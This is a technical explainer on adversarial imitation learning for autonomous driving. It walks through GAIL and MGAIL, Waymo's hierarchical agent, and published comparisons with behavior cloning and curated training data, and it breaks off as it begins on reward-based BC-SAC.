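*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the basic method, GAIL. The idea comes from image generation, where one network produces artificial pictures while another learns to distinguish them from real photographs. In GAIL, the policy produces behavior instead of pictures, and the other network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state $s$ and action $a$ came from the expert.

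The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\omega}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D_\omega(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\log\big(1-D_\omega(s,a)\big)\big] - \lambda H(\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the parameters of the policy and the discriminator. The first average runs over the demonstrations and the second over states that the policy reaches when it acts for itself. The discriminator raises the total by giving high values to the expert's behavior and low values to the policy's. The policy lowers it by behaving in ways that earn high values. $H$ measures how varied the policy's actions are, and $\lambda$ sets how much that variety counts. (Ho and Ermon's discriminator estimates the probability that the behavior came from the policy. The formula above uses Waymo's labels, which are the other way round.)

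Training repeats three steps. The policy acts in the simulator, the discriminator takes a small learning step on this behavior and on demonstrations, and the policy takes a small step toward behavior that the discriminator scores as more expert-like. If training succeeds, the policy's behavior becomes indistinguishable from the demonstrations and $D$ is 0.5 everywhere.

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator depends only on how often each driver gets into a state and takes an action there. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, split this into two ratios. With Waymo's labels, their result is

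$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_E(a\mid s)}\cdot\dfrac{p_\pi(s)}{p_E(s)}}$$

The left ratio compares the actions the policy and the expert choose in a given state, and the right ratio compares how often they get into that state. Suppose a policy drives close to parked cars three times as often as the expert, but once there does what the expert would do. The ratio of actions is 1 and the ratio of states is 3, so $D$ is 0.25 and training pushes the policy away from the parked cars. Behavior cloning compares only actions, so its error here would be zero.

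GAIL therefore matches the whole distribution of states and actions, which Ho and Ermon call the occupancy measure. They use an earlier theorem that only one policy can produce a given occupancy measure, so a perfect match would copy the expert's actions too. In that ideal case, behavior cloning and GAIL would arrive at the same policy. In practice, the two methods differ in how they rank imperfect policies.

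Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Behavior cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance at making a humanoid figure walk, while GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried. Behavior cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, moving a simple arm to a target. GAIL also needed a lot of simulated practice, about as much as the experts had needed to learn the tasks from rewards.

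### Getting the signal back to earlier actions

GAIL needs so much practice because it treats the simulator as a black box. It can observe that a sequence of actions ended badly, but it can't calculate how a slightly different action would have changed the ending. Instead, it tries many actions and makes the ones with good results more likely. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total score that followed an action, the estimated direction of improvement is

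$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\; Q(s,a)\big]$$

This estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose each of 150 steps moves a car sideways by a random amount, and the score is proportional to the car's final sideways position. To estimate the first step's effect on the score, GAIL has to separate it from the effects of the other 149. Even after subtracting the average score, a standard way to reduce noise, the estimate from one simulated drive has a standard deviation about 12 times the size of the effect. Reducing the error to 10% of the effect's size takes about 15,000 drives.

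Baram, Anschel and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Adversarial Imitation Learning*, published the model-based version, MGAIL, which calculates the effect directly. This takes two changes. One is the reparameterization trick, which separates the randomness in an action from the policy's part in it:

$$a_t = \mu_\theta(s_t) + \sigma_\theta(s_t)\,\xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

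The policy outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and a random number generator supplies $\xi$. With $\xi$ fixed, the action is an ordinary function of the policy's parameters, so we can use calculus to find how a small change in the parameters would change the action.

The other change is a simulator whose rule for the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, is also differentiable. The effect of the parameters on the next state is then

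$$\frac{d s_{t+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\,\frac{d s_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{d a_t}{d\theta}$$

The left term of the sum includes the effects of all earlier actions, since they determined $s_t$. Training applies this rule backward from the end of the drive. If the discriminator gives a low value at step 150, the calculation shows how the action at step 1 contributed. In the example with the sideways steps, a single drive gives the exact answer.

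Baram and colleagues tried the method on two simulated walking robots. With only four demonstrations for the two-legged robot, MGAIL averaged a score of 6,916, with a spread of 115. The published GAIL results averaged 4,878, with a spread of 2,848, so GAIL evidently failed in some runs.

The drawback is that if the simulator's rule is unknown, as it was for these robots, a network has to learn it first. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes GAIL as using an approximate gradient in the real environment, and MGAIL as using the true gradient in an approximate environment. Errors in the learned rule can bias the gradient badly enough to stop the policy from learning.

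### One training step in Waymo's agent

Waymo researchers had already used model-based adversarial imitation in Symphony, a 2022 system that produces simulated road users for testing self-driving cars. Symphony also searches several possible continuations in parallel and compares them with what happened next. A car on the road can't do that, so Bronstein and colleagues left out the search when they adapted the method to the car itself. They call their agent hierarchical because it has a route planner above the learned policy.

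For the segment in which a delivery van blocks half the lane, the route planner finds the fastest route to the destination before any learning happens. It searches a map of points along each lane. Links between the points represent staying in the lane, turning, merging or changing lanes, and each link is weighted by how long that maneuver has taken in the past. The expert tried to follow this route during data collection, so the policy receives the same route in training.

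The policy then compresses the scene into a summary, which is a fixed-size list of numbers. Small networks first process the five groups of input separately. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then goes through the groups in turn and adds relevant information from each to the summary. A gated recurrent unit carries information from one snapshot to the next, so the policy can account for what happened a moment earlier.

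From this summary, the policy produces its mixture of eight bell curves over possible changes in the car's position and heading:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \phi_\theta^i(s)\;\mathcal{N}\big(a \mid \mu_\theta^i(s),\, \Sigma_\theta^i(s)\big)$$

Each curve has a center $\mu^i$, a spread $\Sigma^i$ and a weight $\phi^i$, and the weights sum to 1. Bronstein and colleagues use the reparameterization trick here too, but they don't explain how they handle the discrete choice between curves.

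The simulator adds the chosen change to the car's current state:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t$$

This rule is exact and differentiable, so Waymo doesn't need to train a network to learn it. It also allows movements a real car can't make, such as sliding sideways, so a real car would need a separate controller to follow the requested path as closely as it could. The policy takes the new position as its next input and continues through the segment while the other road users repeat their recorded movements.

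The discriminator, which has its own transformer, now compares the states from this simulated drive with states from the recording. It doesn't receive the actions, but each action shows up in the state that follows. Three losses drive the learning. Two of them are adversarial:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_E}[\log D_\omega(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}[\log(1-D_\omega(s))]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_\theta}[\log D_\omega(s)]$$

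$\mathcal{L}_D$ changes only the discriminator and trains it to tell the two drivers apart. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two logarithms and omits the minus signs. Minimizing it would push the output to 0 or 1 whatever the data, so it is probably a misprint, and the version here is the standard one.) $\mathcal{L}_P$ changes only the policy. It uses $-\log D$ where Ho and Ermon's formula would have $\log(1-D)$, which gives a stronger learning signal to a policy that still drives badly. When $D$ is 0.01, the signal is 99 times as strong.

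The third loss, $\mathcal{L}_{BC}$, is ordinary behavior cloning. Each adversarial loss has twice its weight, so up to a constant factor the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = 2\,\mathcal{L}_D + 2\,\mathcal{L}_P + \mathcal{L}_{BC}$$

The losses are on different scales, so the weights don't mean the adversarial part has exactly twice the influence. After the update, the next segments go through the same steps.

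Behavior cloning probably helps in two ways. It gives the policy a definite target early in training, when the discriminator has learned little. It also keeps the policy from dropping reasonable choices. A policy that always waits behind the van may look human in any one drive, even if half of the human drivers went around it. Behavior cloning heavily penalizes the policy whenever it gives a low probability to something the expert did.

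### What the losses detect when a car drifts

The car that moves one centimeter too far to the right at every snapshot shows the difference between the two kinds of training. Suppose the policy outputs a single bell curve for the sideways step, with a standard deviation of five centimeters and a center one centimeter to the right of the expert's. The behavior cloning loss is then higher by $1^2/(2\cdot 5^2) = 0.02$ at every snapshot. The increase is the same for a policy whose error alternates between left and right, although that car stays within a centimeter of where it should be.

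For the adversarial loss, assume the expert's distance from the lane center follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 centimeters. The simulated car, which always takes the middle of its own bell curve, drifts from 0 to 150 centimeters over ten seconds and spends equal time at every distance. The best possible discriminator for these positions gives the following results.

| Time | Distance from lane center | Extra BC loss | Discriminator's output $D$ | Adversarial loss, $-\log D$ |
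|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 cm | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 1.3 s | 20 cm | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 3.3 s | 50 cm | 0.02 | 0.12 | 2.15 |
| 6.7 s | 100 cm | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 11.4 |

The adversarial loss rises as the car gets farther from the expert's positions, while the behavior cloning loss, which is computed only at those positions, stays the same. The adversarial loss also gives the strongest correction to early steps, where it is most useful. Moving the first step one centimeter to the left would shift all 150 later positions by the same amount, while changing the last step would affect only the final position. The signal for the first step is therefore about 70 times as strong as for the last, ignoring how the policy would react to the changed positions. The discriminator could detect little about the policy whose errors alternate, except that the policy keeps to the middle more exactly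 than people do.

This is how the method addresses covariate shift, and why worst-case bounds for methods of this type can grow more slowly with the length of the drive. A real discriminator is a network trained on limited data, so its output will be much less precise than in the table.

### A crash is just another difference from the expert

Suppose the drifting car touches the parked cars at 90 centimeters. The adversarial loss rises by about 0.22 when the car moves from 89 to 90 centimeters, and by about 0.23 when it moves from 90 to 91 and scrapes a door. The scrape itself adds nothing to the loss. In Waymo's simulator, the contact doesn't stop the car, because the next position is always the current one plus the step.

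A discriminator that also receives the boxes around the parked cars could do better. Overlapping boxes almost never occur in the expert's driving, so they make it easy to tell that the policy was driving. But a car that stands still on an empty road for no reason may be just as easy to identify. The loss measures how much a state differs from the expert's and has no separate term for harm. Bronstein and colleagues deliberately kept collisions and the other test measures out of training, and they suggest improving the policy with safety constraints and reinforcement learning. They also write that any imitation policy used for planning needs further safeguards to enforce hard limits such as avoiding collisions.

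Rare hazards also remain rare in training because each simulated drive starts from a recorded segment. A car coming the wrong way appears about as often in simulation as in the recordings. If it makes up one part in 1.8 million of the recordings, 50 million training segments would include it only about 28 times. The policy can vary its response each time, but the discriminator has very few examples of how the expert responded.

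With so few examples, the discriminator may even penalize a good response. Ho and Ermon point out that a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most of the states and actions the expert might have produced, and that matching the demonstrations exactly would force the policy to avoid all the missing ones. If every recorded driver stopped for the wrong-way car, the discriminator might give a low value to a policy that safely turned into a driveway. A neural network partly fills such gaps by producing similar outputs for similar states, but the training data do little to constrain its output in an unusual scene.

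### Unstable training and traffic that doesn't react

The discriminator learns from the policy's driving, which changes with every update, so it has to keep adapting. Baram and colleagues tried to stabilize training by starting with behavior cloning or by repeatedly resetting the learning rate, but neither helped much. Adding noise to the expert's data worked better. Without the noise, the discriminator could always find some difference between the policy's driving and the expert's, however small, and the policy got little useful guidance.

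Their other practical advice doesn't seem to transfer well between tasks. They found that the discriminator should be about twice as large as the policy network, but the internal summary in Waymo's discriminator is half the size of the one in its policy network.

Sending the signal back through many steps can also produce enormous corrections to the early actions. If the policy responds to being one centimeter off by moving another half a millimeter in the same direction, the effect of a small change grows by 5% per step. After 150 steps, it is about 1,500 times as large. Waymo limits the size of the gradient to keep such an update from wrecking the policy, but this doesn't make the correction more accurate.

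Training with log playback may also discourage early braking, even where it would be wise. The recorded vehicles don't react to the policy, so a car behind can hit it when it brakes early, and the resulting state looks nothing like expert driving. Bronstein and colleagues suggest training the policy alongside reactive agents, which they used only for testing.

### Closed-loop imitation without a discriminator

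Adversarial imitation is still in use. The supplement to *RoaD* (2026) lists DecompGAIL among the strong entries in Waymo's traffic simulation contest. But much of the recent work still trains policies in simulation while replacing the discriminator with something simpler.

One option is to measure the distance to the expert's path directly. Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation*, let a policy drive in Waymax, a differentiable simulator based on Waymo's recordings, and calculated how each action should change to bring the car closer to its recorded path. They kept the gradients manageable by letting them flow back to earlier steps only through the policy's memory, not through the car's earlier positions. They also returned the car to the recorded path from time to time, less often as training went on.

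The table shows their results for a simple model of how a car moves. The rates are based on the best of 32 attempts at each scene, so they would be worse with a single attempt.

| Training | Other vehicles in the test | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Log playback | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| Differentiable simulation | Log playback | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| Behavior cloning | Reactive | 26.5% | 21.3% |
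| Differentiable simulation | Reactive | 27.1% | 5.6% |

The new method kept the car on the road much better in both tests, but its advantage in collisions disappeared when other vehicles reacted to the car. It may have learned to fit in with the recorded movements of those vehicles, which changed once they could react. The behavior cloning baseline was also weak. A cloned policy from an earlier study, which received a route and chose from a fixed set of actions, collided in only 4.6% of scenes with reactive traffic.

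Differentiable simulation doesn't solve the problem of penalizing crashes, either. Nachkov and colleagues note that a collision in Waymax is a yes-or-no event, so it provides no gradient to train on. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) warns that fully differentiable training can also leak information from later steps into earlier predictions, which encourages shortcuts that won't work on the road.

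*Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) avoids these gradients. Its method, CAT-K, starts with a cloned policy and lets it drive in simulation. At each step, CAT-K takes the policy's $K$ most likely actions and carries out the one that ends closest to the next recorded position. It then trains the policy to choose the action, out of all possible actions, that would have brought the car closest to that position. If the recorded driver turned left and the policy slightly prefers going straight, the simulated car still turns left, with small errors typical of the policy, so the recording remains a sensible target.

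The extra training helped only when it was guided. Letting the policy choose at random from its five most likely actions lowered its realism score, which measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, from 0.758 to 0.648. CAT-K with 32 actions raised the score to 0.762. After CAT-K training, a network with 7 million parameters beat one of the same family with 102 million on Waymo's public leaderboard.

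CAT-K reduced collisions from 5.7% to 4.2% of eight-second drives for a policy that controls only the car itself. That is roughly 50 collisions against 37 in 880 scenes, so the difference could still be chance. Continuing to train with plain behavior cloning for the same number of passes through the data raised the rate to 6.0%, so more training alone didn't explain the improvement.

*RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to policies with continuous outputs, including those that drive from camera images. The policy drives in simulation, guided by the expert's recording, and the resulting drives become new demonstrations. According to NVIDIA's *RoaD* page, the method requires orders of magnitude less data than reinforcement learning.

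Staying close to the recording keeps the corrections valid, but it gives the policy little practice at recovering from large mistakes. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) drops the guidance and trains the policy to return to the recorded path from wherever it has drifted. This covers worse mistakes, but the recorded path may no longer make sense from there. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) points out that the states a policy reaches by itself vary in how recoverable they are and can produce unreliable corrections.

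Another approach uses world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change. *Dream to Drive* (Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues, 2025) trains world models with gradients from the Waymax simulator and then uses them to plan. A network therefore learns from the simulator what its actions lead to, as well as which actions to take.

*Lao Siji* (2026) applies closed-loop training to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in scenes reconstructed from real drives. In each of five rounds, the current policy drives through the training scenes, and the next version learns from all the data collected so far. For scenes outside the first round, the method keeps only the states before the first infraction. Some of these states come with a corrected path to copy, while others have only a penalty for plans that leave too little clearance. Engineers have to specify this preference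 for clearance because the recordings don't contain it.

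## Does adversarial imitation help more than extra or better-chosen data?

Adversarial imitation needs a simulator and a second network, and its training can be unstable. A company could instead put the same effort into collecting more driving data or choosing better examples from the data it already has. Comparing these options requires experiments that change the method while keeping the data fixed, and preferably some that change both.

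### Three policies trained on the same recordings

Bronstein and colleagues trained three versions of their San Francisco policy on the same 8 million segments. One used only behavior cloning (BC), one used only the adversarial losses (MGAIL), and one used both. They tested all three on 82,198 segments, an unbiased sample of dense city driving. Each policy received the expert's route, and the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

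| Training | Collisions | Left the road | Left the route | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 4.60% | 0.75% | 0.69% | 94.18% |
| MGAIL | 1.20% | 0.77% | 0.74% | 97.45% |
| MGAIL and BC | 0.77% | 0.37% | 0.69% | 98.22% |
| Replayed expert | 0.05% | 0.26% | 1.07% | 98.62% |

MGAIL had 74% fewer collisions than BC, and the combination had 83% fewer, without any extra driving data. If a cloned policy's collisions fell with the amount of data according to a power law with an exponent of 0.5, BC would need 36 times as many recordings to achieve the same 83% reduction. With an exponent of 0.188, which the Li Auto study measured for path error, it would need more than 13,000 times as many. Nobody knows the right exponent for collisions, but extra data would have to be extremely effective at reducing them to match the change of method.

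MGAIL alone was no better than BC at staying on the road, which is surprising for a method meant to correct drift. The route probably explains this, because a drifting car can steer back toward the route's points. When the researchers withheld the route, BC left the road in 2.21% of segments and MGAIL in 1.00%.

The best policy succeeded almost as often as the expert but collided about 15 times as often. Most of the expert's failures were departures from the planned route, which may be harmless. The best policy collided once every 22 minutes of simulated driving, compared with once every 3.6 minutes for BC. Log playback inflates the policies' collision rates somewhat. The published margins of error cover the choice of test segments but not differences between training runs, though so large a gap between the best policy and BC is unlikely to come from one lucky run.

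### New routes and reactive traffic

Collisions are easier to avoid when a policy follows the expert's route, because the recorded traffic left room for the expert there. Bronstein and colleagues therefore picked 18,593 segments where the route planner had found more than one route, such as going straight or turning right, and had the policies follow a route the expert had not taken. They also repeated the test on 4,406 crowded scenes, with and without reactive agents. The table shows the collision rates.

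| Test | BC | MGAIL | MGAIL and BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's route, log playback | 4.94% | 1.31% | 0.67% |
| New route, log playback | 11.09% | 4.78% | 4.41% |
| New route, crowded scenes, log playback | 32.29% | 15.70% | 14.09% |
| New route, crowded scenes, reactive agents | 17.22% | 9.48% | 7.27% |

The combined method had 86% fewer collisions than BC on the expert's route and 60% fewer on new routes. The smaller reduction on new routes is probably due in part to the recorded cars, which don't make way for the policy. The combined method still had 58% fewer collisions than BC in the crowded scenes with reactive agents, so replaying recorded traffic doesn't fully explain its advantage.

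The reactive agents had also learned from a mixture of MGAIL and BC losses, which may favor a policy trained the same way. A rate of 7.27% is still about one collision in every 14 segments. The reactive agents may be at fault in some of these collisions, but the researchers found it hard to tell.

The cloning loss became less useful on new routes. Adding it to MGAIL made no clear difference to collisions under log playback, although it cut the rate of leaving the road from 3.16% to 1.60%. When Bronstein and colleagues varied the mixture of the two losses, the best mixtures gave more weight to the adversarial loss, and even more on new routes.

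### Where the lead was largest

Bronstein and colleagues also grouped their test segments by difficulty score. The hardest group had 2,401 segments with the expert's route and 302 with a new one. All the policies and the expert did worse as the segments got harder.

The policies trained with MGAIL succeeded more often than BC in every group, and their lead was largest in the hardest one. The same pattern held for collisions and for leaving the road or the route. MGAIL alone did at least as well as the combination in the easiest group, but the combination did better on segments of average or greater difficulty.

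Adversarial training helped most on the hardest segments, even though it used no more examples of hard driving than BC did. This may be because hard segments leave little room for error. A car that has drifted half a meter is fine on an empty street but may hit a van that blocks half the lane.

All of these policies learned from the same recordings, so the experiment can't show whether better-chosen recordings would have helped BC just as much.

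### Changing the method and the data together

Driving experiments that vary both the training method and the training data are hard to find. The clearest comes from Lu and colleagues, who mainly studied a method that adds rewards to cloning (BC-SAC) but also trained BC and MGAIL policies for comparison. They used three training sets:

- the full set, with 6.4 million ten-second segments
- the hardest tenth of a separate collection of 4 million segments, which gives 400,000
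- the hardest 1% of that collection, which gives 40,000

The researchers trained each policy three times with different random seeds. A policy fails a segment if the car collides or leaves the road at any moment. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the failure rate across the three runs.

| Method and training set | Hardest 1% of test segments | Hardest 10% | Full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
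| BC, full set | 9.74 ± 0.49% | 6.72 ± 0.47% | 4.35 ± 0.27% |
| MGAIL, full set | 7.28 ± 0.98% | 4.22 ± 0.77% | 2.48 ± 0.29% |
| BC, hardest tenth | 5.79 ± 0.82% | 3.45 ± 0.72% | 3.64 ± 0.31% |
| MGAIL, hardest tenth | 4.21 ± 0.95% | 2.57 ± 0.52% | 2.45 ± 0.35% |
| BC, hardest 1% | 7.66 ± 1.13% | 7.84 ± 0.92% | 6.85 ± 0.65% |
| MGAIL, hardest 1% | 4.24 ± 0.95% | 3.16 ± 0.43% | 3.79 ± 0.46% |

BC trained on the full set is a natural baseline because it is what a company would get by simply collecting a lot of driving data and imitating it. The next table shows how much each change reduced the baseline's failures.

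| Change | Hardest 1% of test segments | Hardest 10% | Hardest half | Full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to MGAIL | −25% | −37% | −34% | −43% |
| Switch to the hardest tenth | −41% | −49% | −47% | −16% |
| Both | −57% | −62% | −57% | −44% |

On the hardest segments, choosing hard training data reduced failures more than changing the method did. BC, the simpler method, failed less often when trained on 400,000 hard segments than MGAIL did when trained on 6.4 million ordinary ones.

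The two improvements also work well together. On the hardest 1% of test segments, switching to MGAIL alone leaves 75% of the failures, and switching to hard data alone leaves 59%. Doing both would leave 44% if the effects were independent, and in the experiment it left 43%, so hard data and adversarial training don't seem to fix the same set of failures.

The order reverses on the full test set, where MGAIL reduced failures by 43% and hard data by 16%. Once a policy used MGAIL, switching to hard data made practically no difference (2.48% compared with 2.45%). This is probably because drift affects all driving, so practice in the simulator helps everywhere, whereas hard recordings mainly help in hard situations.

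### How reliable is the comparison?

The ranking on the hardest segments could be due to chance. The difference there between MGAIL trained on the full set and BC trained on the hardest tenth is 1.49 percentage points, only about twice its standard error, with three runs of each. The opposite ranking on the full test set is much more certain, with a difference of nearly five standard errors.

Lu and colleagues also took the hard training sets and the hard test sets from the same collection of 4 million segments, while the full training set came from a different one. If the smaller collection covers a particular period, the hard training sets may contain the same roadworks or the same perception-system quirks as the hard tests. Some of the apparent benefit of training on difficult segments would then come from this overlap.

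One pair of results suggests that the two test sets may differ in more than difficulty. BC trained on the hardest tenth of the data failed in 2.71% of the hardest half of segments but in 3.64% of the full test set. If the test sets differed only in difficulty, the policy would have to fail in about 4.6% of the easier half, which is more often than in the harder half. That could happen if the policy was trained on very little easy driving, but another difference between the test sets would also explain the results.

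The methods also differed in more than their losses. The BC policy chose from 217 fixed combinations of steering and acceleration, with only seven levels of acceleration. Lu and colleagues based their MGAIL policies on the hierarchical agent, whose outputs are continuous. They don't state whether these policies also used the cloning loss, which reduced collisions by another third in the San Francisco tests. The difference in outputs is probably not the main reason for MGAIL's lead over BC, because the lead was even larger when Bronstein and colleagues gave both methods the same kind of output.

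Every test used log playback. Reactive agents didn't change the order of BC and MGAIL in the San Francisco tests. No comparable test shows whether hard data would still help BC as much if the traffic reacted.

### Training on only the hardest 1%

The two methods behaved very differently when trained on the smallest training set, which holds about 111 hours of driving, compared with nearly 18,000 in the full set.

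On the hardest test segments, MGAIL failed about as often when trained on the hardest 1% of the data (4.24%) as when trained on the hardest tenth (4.21%). BC's failure rate rose from 5.79% with the hardest tenth to 7.66% with the hardest 1%, though this was still lower than when BC was trained on all the data. Across the full test set, BC trained on the hardest 1% failed in 6.85% of segments, almost twice as often as with the hardest tenth. Lu and colleagues think imitation needs large amounts of data because it has to infer what good driving is from examples.

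MGAIL's failure rate on the full test set also rose, from 2.45% to 3.79%, presumably because its training data included too little ordinary driving. Its progress along the route varied a lot between runs, so at least one of the three policies may have been driving very slowly.

Even so, MGAIL trained on 40,000 hard segments had a lower average failure rate than BC trained on 6.4 million segments in every test. On the hardest segments, it failed less than half as often. On the full test set, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is the most direct evidence that a better method and a careful choice of data can replace a very large amount of ordinary driving data, although it doesn't separate their effects.

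### Does the benefit come from the discriminator?

MGAIL may outperform BC because of the discriminator or simply because the policy drives during training. Knowing which matters would help a company that wants the benefit without the trouble of adversarial training.

Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues (2025), at the engineering company Bosch, compared the options using nearly the same network each time in *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*. They were training simulated road users rather than a policy for a real car. They used 16 hours of drone recordings from German highway entries and exits. In the test, the trained policy controlled all the vehicles in a scene for ten seconds.

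One of their methods, like Nachkov and colleagues' method, has no discriminator and penalizes the policy for its distance from the recorded paths while it drives. The BC and MGAIL policies in the table each output a single bell curve.

| Training | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 2.67 ± 0.11% | 6.42 ± 0.42% |
| MGAIL and BC | 1.70 ± 0.58% | 2.95 ± 1.20% |
| Distance from the recorded path, while driving | 0.51 ± 0.11% | 0.68 ± 0.31% |
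| Distance from the recorded path and MGAIL | 0.39 ± 0.06% | 0.59 ± 0.35% |

Driving during training accounted for most of the improvement. The simple distance penalty did much better than MGAIL with BC, and adding a discriminator to it helped only slightly more. When the policy trained with MGAIL and BC used a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single one, its collision rate was 2.87 ± 2.42%, so some runs were probably no better than plain BC.

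Bitzer and colleagues conclude only that training without a discriminator can be competitive in highway scenarios. This approach may work less well in a city, because drivers there often have several reasonable choices and the distance penalty favors only the recorded one. The result still makes it doubtful that the discriminator alone explains MGAIL's lead in San Francisco.

### Thirty-six minutes of demonstrations

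If practice can replace recorded driving, a policy might need very few demonstrations. Couto and Antonelo (2023) tested an extreme case in *Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Mid-level Input Generation for Autonomous Driving*. Their system, hGAIL, learned from about 36 minutes of demonstrations, in which an automated expert drove ten routes through a town in the CARLA simulator.

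One network in hGAIL turns three camera images into a simple top-down map of the road, and a second network steers using that map. The steering network learns by ordinary GAIL with a small amount of BC, without gradients from the simulator. It trained for about 1.1 million simulator steps, or around 30 hours of driving if each step lasts a tenth of a second, as in the demonstrations.

The researchers then tested hGAIL, without other traffic, in a second town where it had not been trained. It completed 47 of 48 turns at junctions, while a cloned policy trained on the same demonstrations completed 24. The cloned policy never finished a whole route.

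However, hGAIL had other advantages besides adversarial training. Its map network kept learning from the simulator's correct maps during practice, whereas the cloned policy's map network learned only from the 36 minutes of demonstrations. hGAIL's training also included some hand-written rules, for example one that pushed the policy toward braking in the steps before a collision.

The same research group later showed how much of the gap cloning could close without any practice. Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, trained cloned policies on eight of the ten routes, this time with traffic lights. They gave the policies the correct map, so poor vision could not be the problem. They also changed how much each example counts, using the weight

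$$w_i = \frac{1}{\hat g(a_i)}$$

where $\hat g(a_i)$ estimates how common the expert's action $a_i$ is in the demonstrations. Driving straight at a steady speed is very common and gets a small weight. Accelerating hard when a light turns green is the rarest action and gets a large one.

The tests used a driving score out of 100, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. In the new town, ordinary cloning scored 34 and ran about three red lights per kilometer, while weighted cloning scored 98 and ran none. Adding the weights took almost no extra effort and no new recordings, and it brought a policy that had failed most of the time close to its expert's performance.

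The streets were otherwise empty, and giving rare actions more weight does not necessarily emphasize rare dangers. If a cyclist passes close by and the policy should keep driving straight, that moment gets no extra weight. The result still shows that a weak cloning baseline can make adversarial training look more necessary than it is.

hGAIL also had limits in traffic. When Couto and Antonelo added pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic lights, it scored 82 in the training town and 45 in the new one. The expert scored only 46 in the new town, so hGAIL copied it quite well by this measure. But hGAIL hit other vehicles there about once per kilometer, roughly three times as often as the expert.

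### The missing curve

To settle the question, researchers could train BC and MGAIL policies on, for example, 1%, 10% and 100% of the same recordings, repeat this with hard segments, and test every policy on the same rare situations. If both methods improved at the same rate, BC would need a fixed multiple of MGAIL's data to match it. If BC leveled off at a higher failure rate than MGAIL, no amount of extra data would close the gap.

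There doesn't seem to be a published driving experiment that compares adversarial imitation with extra or better-chosen data. Lu and colleagues come closest, but their smaller training sets are also harder, so quantity and difficulty change together.

The resources needed for simulation may be part of the reason. According to *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from NVIDIA, behavior cloning is still the dominant way to train driving policies. The survey also reports that letting a policy drive during training has become much more complicated now that policies work directly from sensor data, which takes a lot of resources to simulate.

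Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) reduced this cost in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* by building a simulator that draws cars and pedestrians as plain boxes. Their camera-based policies copy a teacher, a small network that had already learned to drive by trial and error. The researchers compared cloning with two versions of DAgger, in which the policy drives and the teacher supplies the right response. In the second version, the policy controls all the vehicles in the scene.

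On 1,000 new scenes, the cloned policy's score stopped improving after around 100 million steps of simulated training driving. The version that controlled every vehicle kept improving and scored higher than both other methods from 10 million steps onward. After the researchers adapted the policies to realistic images, cloning scored 18.6 out of 100 in a separate closed-loop test, ordinary DAgger scored 30.1, and the version that controlled every vehicle scored 33.2.

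This is good evidence that cloning can stop improving while a policy that practices keeps learning. But it isn't a test of adversarial imitation, and a simulated teacher can label any state the policy reaches, which recorded human driving can't do. The 1,000 scenes also weren't selected for difficulty.

Outside driving, adversarial methods sometimes need very few demonstrations. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) tests four simulated walking robots and reports average scores of 99.1 with one demonstration, 98.7 with five, 99.1 with ten and 99.7 with the full set of a million recorded steps. But a walking robot repeats the same few movements, so one recording can show all of them, while even a thousand drives may not include a car coming the wrong way down a one-way street.

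Extra imitation can even worsen a policy that has practiced. *Lao Siji* reports that the closed-loop score rose by 0.033, with an uncertainty range of 0.014 to 0.054, when a block of additional imitation examples was removed from the training recipe. Among the related versions compared, the one with a longer period of ordinary imitation matched the recorded paths most closely in open loop but added the most scenes with an at-fault failure.

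## What do rewards and simulated practice add to imitation?

Adversarial imitation lets a policy practice, but it still scores each drive by how closely it resembles the expert's. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead uses a reward, a hand-written formula that scores each moment of driving by what happens. The policy learns by trial and error to raise its total score. A reward can therefore provide information about harm that recordings of good drivers lack.

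The drawback of a reward is that somebody has to write down what good driving is, which imitation avoids. As a compromise, Lu and colleagues use a reward that covers only safety, and the policy learns everything else from recordings.

### A penalty that starts before the crash

Their method, BC-SAC, adds behavior cloning to an RL algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC). The policy tries to maximize

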